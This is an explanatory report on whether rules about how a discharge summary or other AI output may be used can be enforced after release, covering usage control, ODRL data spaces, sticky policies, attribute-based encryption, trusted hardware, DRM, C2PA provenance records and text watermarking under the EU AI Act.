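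In the hospital example, the hospital's monitor can stop a summary from being sent, but it can't block or observe the insurer's pricing. Basin and colleagues' framework requires every action in a policy to be visible to an observer, so the hospital can't even write "the insurer must not use this for pricing" as a policy for its own monitor.

If a regulator reported each misuse to the hospital, the monitor could observe the misuse but still couldn't block it. The hospital could then enforce a different rule, structured like the one about logins, under which it sends an insurer no summaries for a year after a reported misuse. This would protect later patients, and the prospect of losing access might deter the insurer, but it wouldn't change the premium that prompted the report.

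### Turning duties into something observable

In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) developed this kind of substitution into a general procedure. They consider a data provider that has decided to release data to a recipient and wants to restrict what happens to it next. They use "obligations" more broadly than UCON does, to mean duties about the future. Their examples include deleting data after 30 days, not passing it on, and not processing it for any purpose except a stated one.

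The procedure first identifies the obligations that the provider can control with the available technology. It then identifies those that the provider can at least observe, and weakens the rest until as many as possible become observable. Finally, it attaches a response to each observable obligation, such as a penalty, a lower trust rating or legal action. Pretschner and colleagues compare this with cameras at traffic lights, which can't stop a driver from running a red light but allow the police to fine the driver. The system enforces the response, but the obligation itself may still be broken. Compliance with obligations that remain unobservable depends entirely on trust.

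Purpose restrictions tend to fall into that last group. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) classifies obligations by whether they have a time limit and whether the data's source can observe compliance. One of its examples of an obligation with no time limit and no observable compliance is "only for statistical analysis". A duty to pay a fee within a fixed number of days, by contrast, has a time limit and is easy to check.

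The weakening step requires that breaking the weaker obligation imply breaking the original. For example, a provider can't see whether a recipient has actually erased a file, but may be able to see whether the recipient ran the delete command. If the recipient didn't run it, the file still exists, so the original obligation is broken too.

For the discharge summary, one candidate is "no pricing file may give the summary as a reason for the premium". An auditor who found a file that did so would have proof of a violation, but an insurer could avoid leaving that proof by omitting the reason. Requiring the insurer to send monthly access logs might reveal more, but it wouldn't satisfy the constraint, because an insurer could forget to send a log without having misused the summary. Sending logs would have to be an additional duty with its own penalty.

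Pretschner and colleagues sketch an architecture for the data provider and report no measurements. They say a policy language needs definitions of purposes, but leave these to a separate vocabulary that the article doesn't develop. They also expect the first implementations in fairly controlled settings, such as mobile phones, banks and military organisations, partly because some recipients there can be assumed to break rules by accident. That assumption is reasonable for wards in the same hospital, but much less so for an insurer that would gain from breaking the rule.

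### What researchers built

Later work implemented parts of this programme. *Monitors for Usage Control*, by Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, shows how to build monitors that detect violations after data has been released, so that someone can impose a penalty. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework*, by Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, describes a framework that automatically converts policies into enforcement mechanisms and relies on trusted computing technology. They implemented the mechanisms in an operating system and in an enterprise service bus, software that carries messages between a company's applications.

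Usage control is difficult in practice because the same data exists in many forms. TUM's *Overview* of this research explains that a picture from the internet is at once a set of network packets, an element of a web page, an array of pixels and a file in the browser's cache. A monitor that protects only the file would miss a screenshot. Text is harder to track, because someone can read a summary and type "cardiac patient, follow-up scan due" into another program, which leaves no copy for the software to follow.

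Rules are also harder to enforce when they cover several computers. Kelbert and Pretschner's *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a rule that no more than three employees may ever read a document. If each computer keeps its own count, three people could read the document on each one. A central server can keep the total, but every computer must then report to it constantly, so Kelbert and Pretschner look for ways to distribute the work.

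These controls depend on software that observes events on the recipient's systems, so they suit recipients that have agreed to install it and have reasons to keep it working. They cannot restrict anyone else who obtains the text, because the software is not running on that person's systems.

### European data spaces

Data spaces are meant to create a group of recipients that have agreed in advance. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) describes them as distributed infrastructures that let organisations exchange data while keeping control of their own. Two European initiatives, the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) and Gaia-X, publish specifications for them.

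Each participant keeps its data on its own systems and runs a program called a connector. According to *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026), a company looking for data uses a catalogue service to find a suitable connector and negotiates terms of use with the owner. A clearing house then logs the negotiation and the transfer. The terms are written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which can express permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can read. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) reports that IDSA requires ODRL for all usage-control policies in its protocol, and that Gaia-X has also adopted ODRL.

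This gives declared use a more formal role than it has on a typical model API. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) treats the recipient's request as a second policy listing its intended uses, which software compares with the owner's policy before any data moves. If a hospital's policy allowed only treatment and billing, an insurer that requested a summary for pricing would be refused, but it would receive the summary if it wrote "billing" instead. According to the paper, applications have evaluated ODRL policies in different ways, so it proposes a precise common meaning for them. Otherwise, one connector could accept a request that another rejects under the same policy.

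Some designs avoid handing over the data. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data* (2026) proposes a data space for vocational education that runs the recipient's computation either in a trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area) or through federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays where it is. The recipient gets only the result, and the system logs each operation with the time, the participant and the outcome of the policy check.

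This prevents reuse of the raw data, provided that the hardware and software work as designed, because the recipient never receives the records. But it doesn't restrict the result, which in the hospital example is the discharge summary. To stop the insurer from using the summary for pricing, the hospital would have to keep it inside the protected environment too, and let the insurer run only an approved billing program on it. That might work for a yes-or-no decision on a bill, but not for a doctor, who has to read the text.

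Researchers have also extended ODRL to AI. *AgentODRL* (2025), which uses language models to translate written policies into ODRL, cites AIUP, a version of ODRL for expressing AI use policies in support of the EU's AI Act. A provider could use AIUP to replace a paragraph in its terms with a statement that a deployer's software can read, but someone would still have to make the software act on it.

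### Usage control for AI agents

In 2026, much of the new interest in usage control comes from work on AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Agents are in some ways well suited to UCON. They can act for a long time, so ongoing checks can stop them partway through, and they affect the world mostly through software tools, so a monitor can intercept their tool calls.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls UCON the closest ancestor of the controls that agents need, but identifies two features it lacked: a subject that chooses its own operations, and effects in other people's systems. In UCON's e-book example, the reader asks to read a book, whereas an agent arranging a patient's discharge might decide for itself to look up an address, write to a pharmacy and send a file to an insurer.

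In UCON, the ongoing check determines whether a particular use may continue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes using it to determine how much freedom to act an agent should keep, given the current evidence and conditions. A hospital might, for instance, let an agent send routine letters while monitoring works normally and restrict it to writing drafts when monitoring fails. These restrictions limit the agent's actions regardless of the user's purpose.

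Working systems already implement parts of UCON. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SAGA, which checks that an agent's credentials are valid and limits its requests. MiniScope cancels session credentials when a user withdraws the authorization behind them, and ceLLMate applies policies that depend on what has happened so far.

The survey also shows why the instant updates in Zhang and colleagues' logic are hard to achieve in practice. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the task to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both could check the quota before either buys, and then both could buy. The system therefore has to check the remaining quota and reserve it in one indivisible step. The same applies to the hospital's monthly limit if many wards send requests at once.

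The effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the operation has progressed. Suppose a hospital withdraws an agent's permission to send summaries to insurers. If the agent hasn't yet called the email tool, the monitor can block the call. If the call is under way and its outcome is unknown, the survey recommends recording the request and its authorization, so that later decisions can account for the possibility that the message was sent. If the insurer has already received the summary, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* states that revoking access can't recall it.

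## Can a policy be made to travel with an output?

A sticky policy is a machine-readable policy that is bound to a piece of data and travels with it. In the simplest version, the hospital labels the discharge summary "treatment and billing only", but anyone can ignore or delete the label. Stronger versions encrypt the summary and release the key only to a recipient who accepts the policy. This gives the hospital some control over the summary after sending it, even if the insurer refuses to install a usage monitor.

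### From a label to a lock

*Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) traces the idea to Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner, who proposed in 2002 that people's privacy preferences should accompany their data wherever it went. Their proposal included no strong way to bind the preferences to the data.

Sticky policies are usage rules that stay attached to data. *Towards Accountable Management of Identity and Privacy* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003), from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, combined them with tracing services, which record who has obtained the data. A second paper from the same year, *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information*, locked the data with identifier-based encryption. Any string of text can serve as an encryption key in this method, so the policy can itself be the key. An authority generates the matching decryption key later, once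 it is satisfied with the recipient. The paper described the resulting enforcement as "strong but not impregnable".

### The protocol

The 2011 version also works with ordinary public-key encryption. Besides the sender and the recipient, it needs a trust authority, an independent body such as a consumer organisation that decides when to release keys. Each party has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which it uses to decrypt and sign. The hospital would send a summary to the insurer as follows.

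1. The hospital writes the policy, generates a random key K and encrypts the summary with it. Nobody can now read the file without K. The encryption guarantees only this, and the policy may still be vague or unlawful.

2. The hospital computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word. It encrypts K and the hash together so that only the trust authority can open them, and signs the result. The insurer receives

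 Policy, Enc(PubTA, K ‖ h(Policy)), Sig(PrivHospital, Enc(PubTA, K ‖ h(Policy))), Enc(K, Summary)

The signature proves that the hospital tied this key to this policy. If the insurer changed "billing" to "any purpose", the hash would no longer match.

3. The insurer forwards the policy and the locked key to the authority, but not the summary. This proves nothing new, but it keeps the medical text away from the authority.

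4. The authority checks the request. A certificate can prove who is asking, and some versions also make the insurer's computer prove which software it is running. The authority can consult a blacklist and demand a signed statement that the insurer will follow the policy. The signature proves that the insurer made the promise, but whether the insurer will keep it remains a matter of trust.

5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts K for the insurer and logs the release. The log is evidence that the insurer received the key on a certain date after giving a certain undertaking. It contains nothing about what happened next.

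The authority learns K, so it could read any summary whose encrypted copy it obtained. Pearson and Casassa Mont suggest splitting the key among several authorities so that a minimum number of pieces is needed to rebuild it. With three authorities and a minimum of two, a single dishonest authority couldn't open the file, and the other two could still provide access if one went offline.

In the hospital example, a patient wants a record to go only to research teams and be deleted after three years, and wants to be notified whenever someone passes it on. Under the protocol, the authority can refuse a key to anyone who isn't a research team. It can notify the patient each time it releases a key, but it can't detect when a team emails a decrypted copy to a colleague. Deletion depends entirely on the team keeping its promise.

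Onward sharing works similarly, and each recipient may add constraints to the policy before passing the package on. For example, an insurer that outsources its claims work could add "delete after 30 days". But if the insurer sends the decrypted text instead of the package, the text arrives without the policy.

A patient may also want to change the policy later. *Sticky Policies*, an entry in the Privacy Patterns catalogue of privacy designs, lists the difficulty of doing this as a weakness, because several copies of the data may exist by then. EnCoRe, the British research project in which Pearson and Casassa Mont worked, kept a register of which organisations had received data and sent them changes in batches. The authority can refuse to issue more keys, but it can't take back one that already works.

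### After someone reads the text

Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that "after the personal data have been decrypted, the binding is broken". An underwriter who opens the summary can retype or paraphrase it, which produces a new text with no policy attached. The underwriter can also remember the words "heart failure" and raise the premium, which even perfect copy protection wouldn't prevent because no copy is made.

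Sending less text is a partial remedy. If a recipient had no compatible system, EnCoRe would assess how far the recipient could be trusted and, where necessary, remove details before releasing the data. For billing, the hospital could send dates and procedure codes without the narrative. This would probably protect the patient more than attaching a policy to the full summary, although a procedure code can reveal a lot about a diagnosis.

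### Attribute-based encryption

Attribute-based encryption removes the need to ask an authority about each file. In the version most relevant here, the sender encrypts the summary under a rule such as "(cardiologist AND this hospital) OR (billing AND this insurer)". A central authority gives each person one key based on their attributes, and the key opens every file whose rule those attributes satisfy. *Comparative Analysis of Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes for Special Internet of Things Applications* (2026) points out that even people who joined the system after the sender encrypted a file may be able to open it.

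Gasparini, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-primitive comparison in CP-ABE*, describe how one established scheme, designed by Waters, does this. The sender picks a random secret s and transmits the message M multiplied by a mask:

C = M × e(g, g)^(αs)

Here g is a public element of a mathematical group, e is a "pairing" that combines two such elements, and α is a number fixed when the authority sets up the system. The sender then splits s into shares that match the rule. For "billing AND this insurer", the shares could be s + r and −r, where r is random. Neither share alone reveals s, but their sum is s. Each attribute in a recipient's key makes one share usable, and a recipient with enough usable shares can compute the mask and divide it out. The authority also builds a different random value into each person's key, so that two people can't pool their attributes to open a file that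 neither could open alone.

The method takes little computing time, and a hospital that discharges 1,800 patients a month would barely notice the delay. Gasparini and colleagues timed rules that required up to 32 attributes, running each operation 1,000 times. With 32 attributes, encryption took about 270 milliseconds on a server, both in Waters's scheme and in a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. Decryption took up to 1.3 seconds in Waters's scheme. The newer scheme decrypted at least 44 times faster, but it couldn't express "or", and issuing a key took about 800 milliseconds, compared with 85 in Waters's. These times hardly depend on the length of the document, because the method encrypts only a short key and ordinary encryption protects the text.

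Complicated rules cause more trouble. Some schemes leave the rule readable, so anyone who sees the file for a summary locked to "oncology" learns something about the patient. Covercrypt, which the European standards body ETSI has standardised, hides the rule, but the recipient's software then has to try its keys one after another. The insurer's case might also need attributes issued by several authorities and a rule containing "not", such as "not in pricing". Argo, Venema and colleagues (2025) noted that schemes offering both existed in theory but nobody had implemented one.

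Attribute-based encryption is very good at enforcing rules about who can open a file. But the recipient contacts nobody before opening it, so no one can log the request or ask for a promise, as the trust authority could. The attribute "billing" also describes only the employee who holds the key, so the same key opens the summary even if that employee is helping a colleague set premiums.

### Use-based privacy in trusted hardware

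*SGX Enforcement of Use-Based Privacy* (Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to control the use itself. Use-based privacy defines privacy as the prevention of harmful uses, and its restrictions cover both the original data and anything derived from it. Each permission in the system specifies who is acting, for what purpose, and with which program. The system relies on SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which can prove to a remote computer which program it is running.

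One study compared three places to put the monitor, using an application that averages data on footballers' mood, sleep and fitness for their coaches. It used synthetic data because the application's terms and Norwegian law ruled out using the players' real data.

| Where the monitor runs | Added delay | Recipients it can restrain |
|---|---|---|
| On the data owner's server | 35–62% | Malicious ones too |
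| In protected hardware at the recipient | About 3% with one policy for the whole dataset | Malicious ones too |
| Inside the recipient's application | 0–14% | Only those that fear detection |

The last arrangement is weaker because it relies on the recipient's programmers to label each operation correctly. When each data point had its own policy, the server that logged requests for later inspection was slower than the one that blocked unauthorised requests.

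A permission specifies a user, a program and a purpose, but the hardware verifies only the program. Login credentials establish who the user is. Birrell and colleagues state that their system doesn't authenticate purposes, and it only records the purpose the user states. Protection against malicious recipients therefore depends on a list of approved programs, which assumes that a standard set of known analysis programs is enough for all sensitive data. Birrell and colleagues also assume that nobody can extract data through side channels (indirect signals such as timing), although other researchers had already found such attacks on SGX.

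Approving programs is a reasonable substitute for approving purposes when each program does one thing, such as computing averages. But a general-purpose model is the same program whether it drafts a follow-up letter or estimates a patient's future claims, so proof that the model is running doesn't show what it is being used for. The hospital could limit its approval to the model combined with a fixed instruction and a filter on its answers, but that combination would no longer be general-purpose.

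### Outputs made from many inputs

A sticky policy is simplest when the data doesn't change, but a model's output is nearly always derived data, produced from the prompt, any documents supplied with it, and what the model learned in training.

Birrell and colleagues' monitor keeps a list of the policies on every value a program has received, and uses it to compute a policy for each new value the program returns. The new policy can be looser than the original ones. In one of their examples, programs may use the raw data only to compute aggregates, but anyone may use the aggregates for any purpose. This makes sense for an average over many people, because it reveals little about any one of them. A summary of one patient's record is different because it is meant to preserve the diagnosis.

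Suppose a model writes a discharge summary from three sources with different restrictions, invented here for illustration.

| Input | Treatment | Billing | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's record | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A licensed drug reference | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Data from a clinical trial | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The cautious rule is to allow only the uses that every input's policy allows. A summary based on the record and the drug reference can then be used for treatment but not billing. Adding the trial data leaves no permitted use. The problem grows with the number of inputs. If each of twenty inputs independently had a 90% chance of allowing billing, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Duties also accumulate, so the summary would inherit the earliest deletion date and every notification requirement.

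To avoid this, each input's policy would have to specify which kinds of processing loosen its restrictions, and someone would have to decide whether a given output qualifies. That decision is hard to automate for text. "The patient attended a follow-up appointment" and "the patient has heart failure" may come from the same record and request, but an insurer would pay much more for the second.

Another difficulty is working out which inputs affected the output. A drug reference may have been in the prompt without affecting a word of the summary, and it seems excessive for its licence to restrict the result. The problem is worse for training data. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) reviews techniques for connecting AI-generated content to its sources, including watermarks and model fingerprints, and concludes that no method yet guarantees complete attribution. Without one, a provider can't list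 the restrictions that an output should inherit from training.

AI agents can add steps between an output and its later uses. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agents that query, transform and remember data, argues that privacy in such systems isn't a property of a single output. An agent that read a summary in March might use it to write an answer in June without repeating any of the summary's sentences.

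The problem is easier in databases because a database can trace a new row to the rows it came from, which nobody can do reliably for a paragraph that a doctor has rewritten. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes moving policy checks out of the agent and into the database it works on, and reports low overhead for an early version. *Data Flow Control* (2026) develops the idea into a policy language that governs how data may be transformed as well as where it may go. For example, an administrator can require every expense a tax agent records to derive from a receipt. The checks don't need a language model, though a policy can call one.

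### Digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) is the longest practical test of controls on released copies. Since the 1990s, publishers of films, music and books have sold encrypted copies that open only on approved devices or software. Publishers face a problem like the hospital's, because they have to let the customer watch the film but not do certain other things with it.

DRM has had some success. It stops most customers from casually copying a film for their friends, and it lets streaming services offer downloads that expire when a subscription ends. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 also prohibits bypassing such protections, so the technology only has to make copying inconvenient and obviously deliberate.

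Digital rights management has not kept popular works from circulating. Programmers defeated the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and one unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone who wants it. The controls also annoyed paying customers, whose purchases sometimes wouldn't play on a new device. Apple removed them from the songs in its music store in 2009. Pearson and Casassa Mont looked at comparable ways of protecting personal data after decryption and found that the available options scaled poorly or required too much of the recipient's hardware and operating system.

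A discharge summary is harder to protect than a film because a brief description can reveal most of its useful content. "Heart failure, scan in six weeks" contains most of what an insurer would want, whereas describing a film to a friend doesn't give away the film. Misuse of a summary can also be harder to detect, because an underwriter can misuse it without making a copy that someone could find, as a film pirate must.

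The hospital has an advantage over the film studio, though, because it can name all its recipients and could stop dealing with some of them. It may send a summary to three organisations, whereas a studio sells to millions of strangers, any one of whom can release a copy. Sticky policies are therefore more promising for holding known recipients to account than for restricting what the public does with an output.

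### Willing recipients

Defenders of sticky policies largely present them this way. Pearson and Casassa Mont offer the technique as a supplement to contracts, and recommend it for services where the extra trust justifies the expense, or for the partners of "goodwilling" enterprises that might encourage its use.

Suppose a claims clerk at the insurer forwards the encrypted summary to the underwriting department by mistake. Anyone there who tries to open it must request a key and accept a policy that excludes pricing. An honest underwriter stops there, so the hospital avoids an accident that a contract clause might not have prevented. An underwriter who signs for "billing" anyway leaves a false statement in the log and can't easily claim later to have misunderstood.

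Birrell and colleagues make this argument more precise. They call a recipient accountable if it will sometimes break the rules for profit but avoids any violation that an auditor might detect. Logging is enough to control such a recipient. The argument is sound, but it depends on the auditor being able to detect the violation, and a trust authority's log shows only that the insurer had the summary. If the premium then goes up, the insurer can reply that the patient disclosed the heart failure on the application form. The log proves very little unless the auditor can also inspect the pricing files, in which case it narrows the search to the applicants whose summaries the insurer opened.

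Adoption was slow even among organisations with reason to cooperate. *Identity = Data + Policies* (2007), a blog post by one of the Hewlett-Packard researchers, reported that little had changed in commercial identity management since the early proposals. By 2011, Pearson and Casassa Mont had built the core mechanisms within EnCoRe but had not yet deployed them with a customer. The recipient has to do much of the work, handling the packaged policies and contacting the authority, while the sender and the patient get most of the benefit.

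### Machine-readable terms for AI

Recent work on AI has returned to the simpler idea of a label that cooperative software can read. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) presents a policy format for applications built on generative models. The format is meant to let lawyers write policies without learning a programming language, and to let software enforce them while the application runs. It also keeps successive versions, so that an organisation can show regulators how its rules changed. These policies govern how the application behaves. A hospital could use one to make its assistant refuse requests about insurance, but not to control a summary that has left the application.

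Other labels apply to material that enters AI systems. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), on copyright in academic publishing, describes RSL, a format for embedding licence terms in a website's headers, feeds and page metadata, where AI companies' crawlers can read them. According to the paper, the terms take effect automatically when a crawler visits, but the crawler would still have to be programmed to follow them.

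A provider could similarly list the permitted uses in the header of every response from its model. The hospital's software could read the header, store it with the summary and warn a clerk who tried to send the file to the wrong department. This would take little work and would catch some mistakes. But if the doctor copied the text into an email, the header would not go with it.

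## Can watermarks and provenance records reveal how an output was used?

A text watermark is part of the wording, so unlike the header, it stays with the text when the doctor pastes it into an email. The other common way to record where content came from is a signed provenance record, stored inside a file, that describes who made it and how they changed it. Both have become much more common since August 2026, when the EU began requiring providers to mark what their models generate. They can't stop the insurer from using the discharge summary, but either might help someone find out afterwards that it did.

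### Signed provenance records

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. PROV describes a history as entities (such as documents), activities (such as drafting) and the agents responsible for them, linked by relations such as "used". In the hospital example, a drafting activity used the patient's record and generated a draft, which a doctor turned into the signed summary. PROV could also record that an activity called "set the premium" used the summary, which is what the hospital most wants to know, but only the insurer could write that entry, and it has no reason to do so.

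The standard that companies have deployed is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). If the hospital's software exported the summary as a PDF, it would attach a credential in the following steps, which the C2PA specification defines:

1. The software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool created it.
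2. It computes a hash of the file's contents and adds that as another assertion, so that a reader can detect any later change.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores all of this in the PDF as a "manifest". Later tools can add manifests of their own, which builds up a history of edits.

A reader's software checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates. C2PA (2025) keeps a second list for the services that time-stamp signatures, so a reader can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the file was signed. The credential normally identifies a product rather than a person. Version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, introduced a default trust list for hardware and software and removed the parts that identified people. A valid credential therefore proves that a certified product made certain statements about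 the file and that nobody has since altered the statements or the signed content, but not that the statements are true.

A missing credential proves almost nothing, because the software may never have written one, or someone may have lost it by taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format. To recover lost credentials, C2PA keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where a reader can find it using the content's watermark or fingerprint. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added a way to embed manifests in plain text files, though retyping the text still loses them.

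The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, measures how much of this information reaches readers. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports a November scan of 7,350 images on 477 news sites. Only 9.9% contained any IPTC metadata fields, which hold details such as the photographer's name and the licence, and 0.54% (about 40 images) had a C2PA manifest. An earlier count, in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, so the share has grown but is still below 1%.

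We can't calculate a survival rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the photographs had a credential to begin with. But IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains that metadata is often lost before an image is published. Some publishers remove it, and so do some of the delivery networks that copy and compress images for them. If press photographs lose their records on the websites of organisations that care about attribution, a discharge summary's record probably won't last long after the document leaves the hospital.

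### Labels that state permitted uses

C2PA's early versions included an assertion about whether others could use a file for AI training or data mining. Version 2.0 removed it, and a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took it over. The group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) lets a person state in a signed manifest whether training is allowed, constrained or not allowed. This is the closest thing to a purpose restriction in the provenance standards that companies have adopted, but hardly anyone uses it. According to IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, only one of 502 publishers, the IPTC itself, had the assertion in its images.

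An early W3C draft goes further by expressing a true purpose restriction in machine-readable form. It extends ODRL, the policy language that European data spaces use, and gives the example of a dataset that others may use to train AI only for "Research and Development". The restriction would also depend on a company's own account of whether its training counts as research.

Website owners have tried to state similar preferences for everything they publish. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, there are at least ten independent ways to do this, in site-wide files, in the headers of web pages and inside images, and they sometimes conflict. The format matters legally because EU copyright law lets publishers opt out of text and data mining only in machine-readable form. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set up the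 AI Preferences working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary. In March 2026, CEPIC's *IPTC Publishes v2.0 of AI opt-out guidelines* reported that the IPTC was still calling for a formal IETF standard. The European Commission is separately drawing up a list of generally accepted opt-out methods, according to the IPTC.

A common vocabulary won't help much if crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, ignore it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may visit. They changed the file on a university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The study could measure compliance because visits appear in a website's logs. A rule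 such as "for search but not for training" would be much harder to check, since a crawler makes the same visit either way.

A restriction that is clear at the source often disappears when someone copies the material into a dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A follow-up in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that forbid commercial use.

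A third study by the group, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined 14,000 web domains. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a large public training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Publishers were stating more restrictions while the datasets built from their work were failing to pass restrictions on.

### How a text watermark works

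A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) from a list of candidates, each with a probability. Often several candidates would do equally well. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's text watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to make such choices. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

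Suppose a model is about to write that a patient should "start" or "begin" a low-salt diet, and gives each word a probability of 50%.

1. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It may draw "start" twice, "begin" twice, or one of each.
2. A secret key, combined with the few preceding words, assigns each candidate a score of 0 or 1. This works like a coin toss that anyone with the key can repeat.
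3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

The key favours "start" after some phrases and "begin" after others, so across many sentences the model still uses each word half the time. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can recompute the scores for a finished text. In ordinary text, about half the words score 1. In this example, the two candidates differ half the time, and the winner then scores 1 in three cases out of four. When the candidates are the same, the winner scores 1 half the time. On average, 62.5% of the words therefore score 1 (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5).

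The next table applies this to different kinds of text. The model had two equally good options for each "free" word and only one for every other word.

| Marked text | Words scoring 1 | Expected in unmarked text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, all free | 125 | 100 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 200 words, 50 free | 106 | 100 | About 1 in 5 |
| 800 words, 200 free | 425 | 400 | About 1 in 24 |
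| 800 words, all free | 500 | 400 | Less than 1 in a billion |

Google DeepMind's method runs many such rounds for each word, which provides more evidence, so real detectors do better than this. Detection still improves with length and gets worse when the model has little choice of wording. Anthropic names factual passages, code and proofread text as weak cases. A discharge summary is another, because it is short and full of drug names, doses and dates that the model mustn't vary.

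### Editing and translation

A watermark usually survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had people heavily paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The study tested an earlier kind of watermark, so the figure is only a rough guide to Claude's. A doctor who thoroughly revises a 300-word summary could easily leave too little of the watermark to detect.

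*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly natural assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality. But a watermark that survives ordinary copying is still useful against people who aren't trying to hide anything.

Mistaking a person's writing for AI writing matters just as much as the reverse error. A letter that a doctor wrote in Polish and had Claude translate into English carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy a release written by a person could likewise give it an AI signature. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* accordingly describes a detected mark as an inconclusive signal that Claude may have processed the text.

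### The EU's marking duty

Until 2026, providers had little commercial reason to watermark text. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI scrapped its watermarking plans after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less with a watermark. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act changed this by requiring providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The law firm Cobalt explains that content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark.

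The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the part for providers.

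The Code generally requires two layers of marking: signed metadata wherever the file format supports it, and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is exempt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers, and that one of the drafting chairs thinks watermarks lower quality only in texts below it. The Code also requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates, but sets no figure.

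Signatories must offer a free way to detect their marks, and they have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, because its results can be misleading. Anthropic's detector is currently open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude outputs. A hospital that wanted to test an insurer's files would probably not qualify.

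Anthropic's list of watermarked models runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although six of the older models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the settings that control randomness. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can usually leave the watermark out, because it controls the software that picks each word.

### Origin and purpose

Suppose an insurance regulator finds a paragraph about a patient's heart failure in a pricing file, and a watermark detector indicates that Claude probably wrote it. The regulator still doesn't know whether the text came from a hospital, or which one, because Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The insurer's own staff may have lawfully asked Claude to write up the patient's application form, which would produce the same watermark.

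The mark is also identical in the copy the cardiologist reads. A watermark records how text was produced, but the purpose of the text is determined only later, when someone acts on it. Even a perfect detector would therefore give the same result for both readers' copies.

A Content Credential could be slightly more useful. If the PDF in the pricing file still had its manifest, signed by the hospital's software, the regulator would have good evidence that the PDF came from the hospital. Like a trust authority's log, this would show that someone had the PDF, but not that they misused it.

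The hospital could also word each recipient's copy slightly differently, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its recipient. This old method for catching leaks might work well if the hospital had sent the summary only to a clinic. It doesn't help when the insurer is an authorised recipient using its own copy for the wrong purpose.

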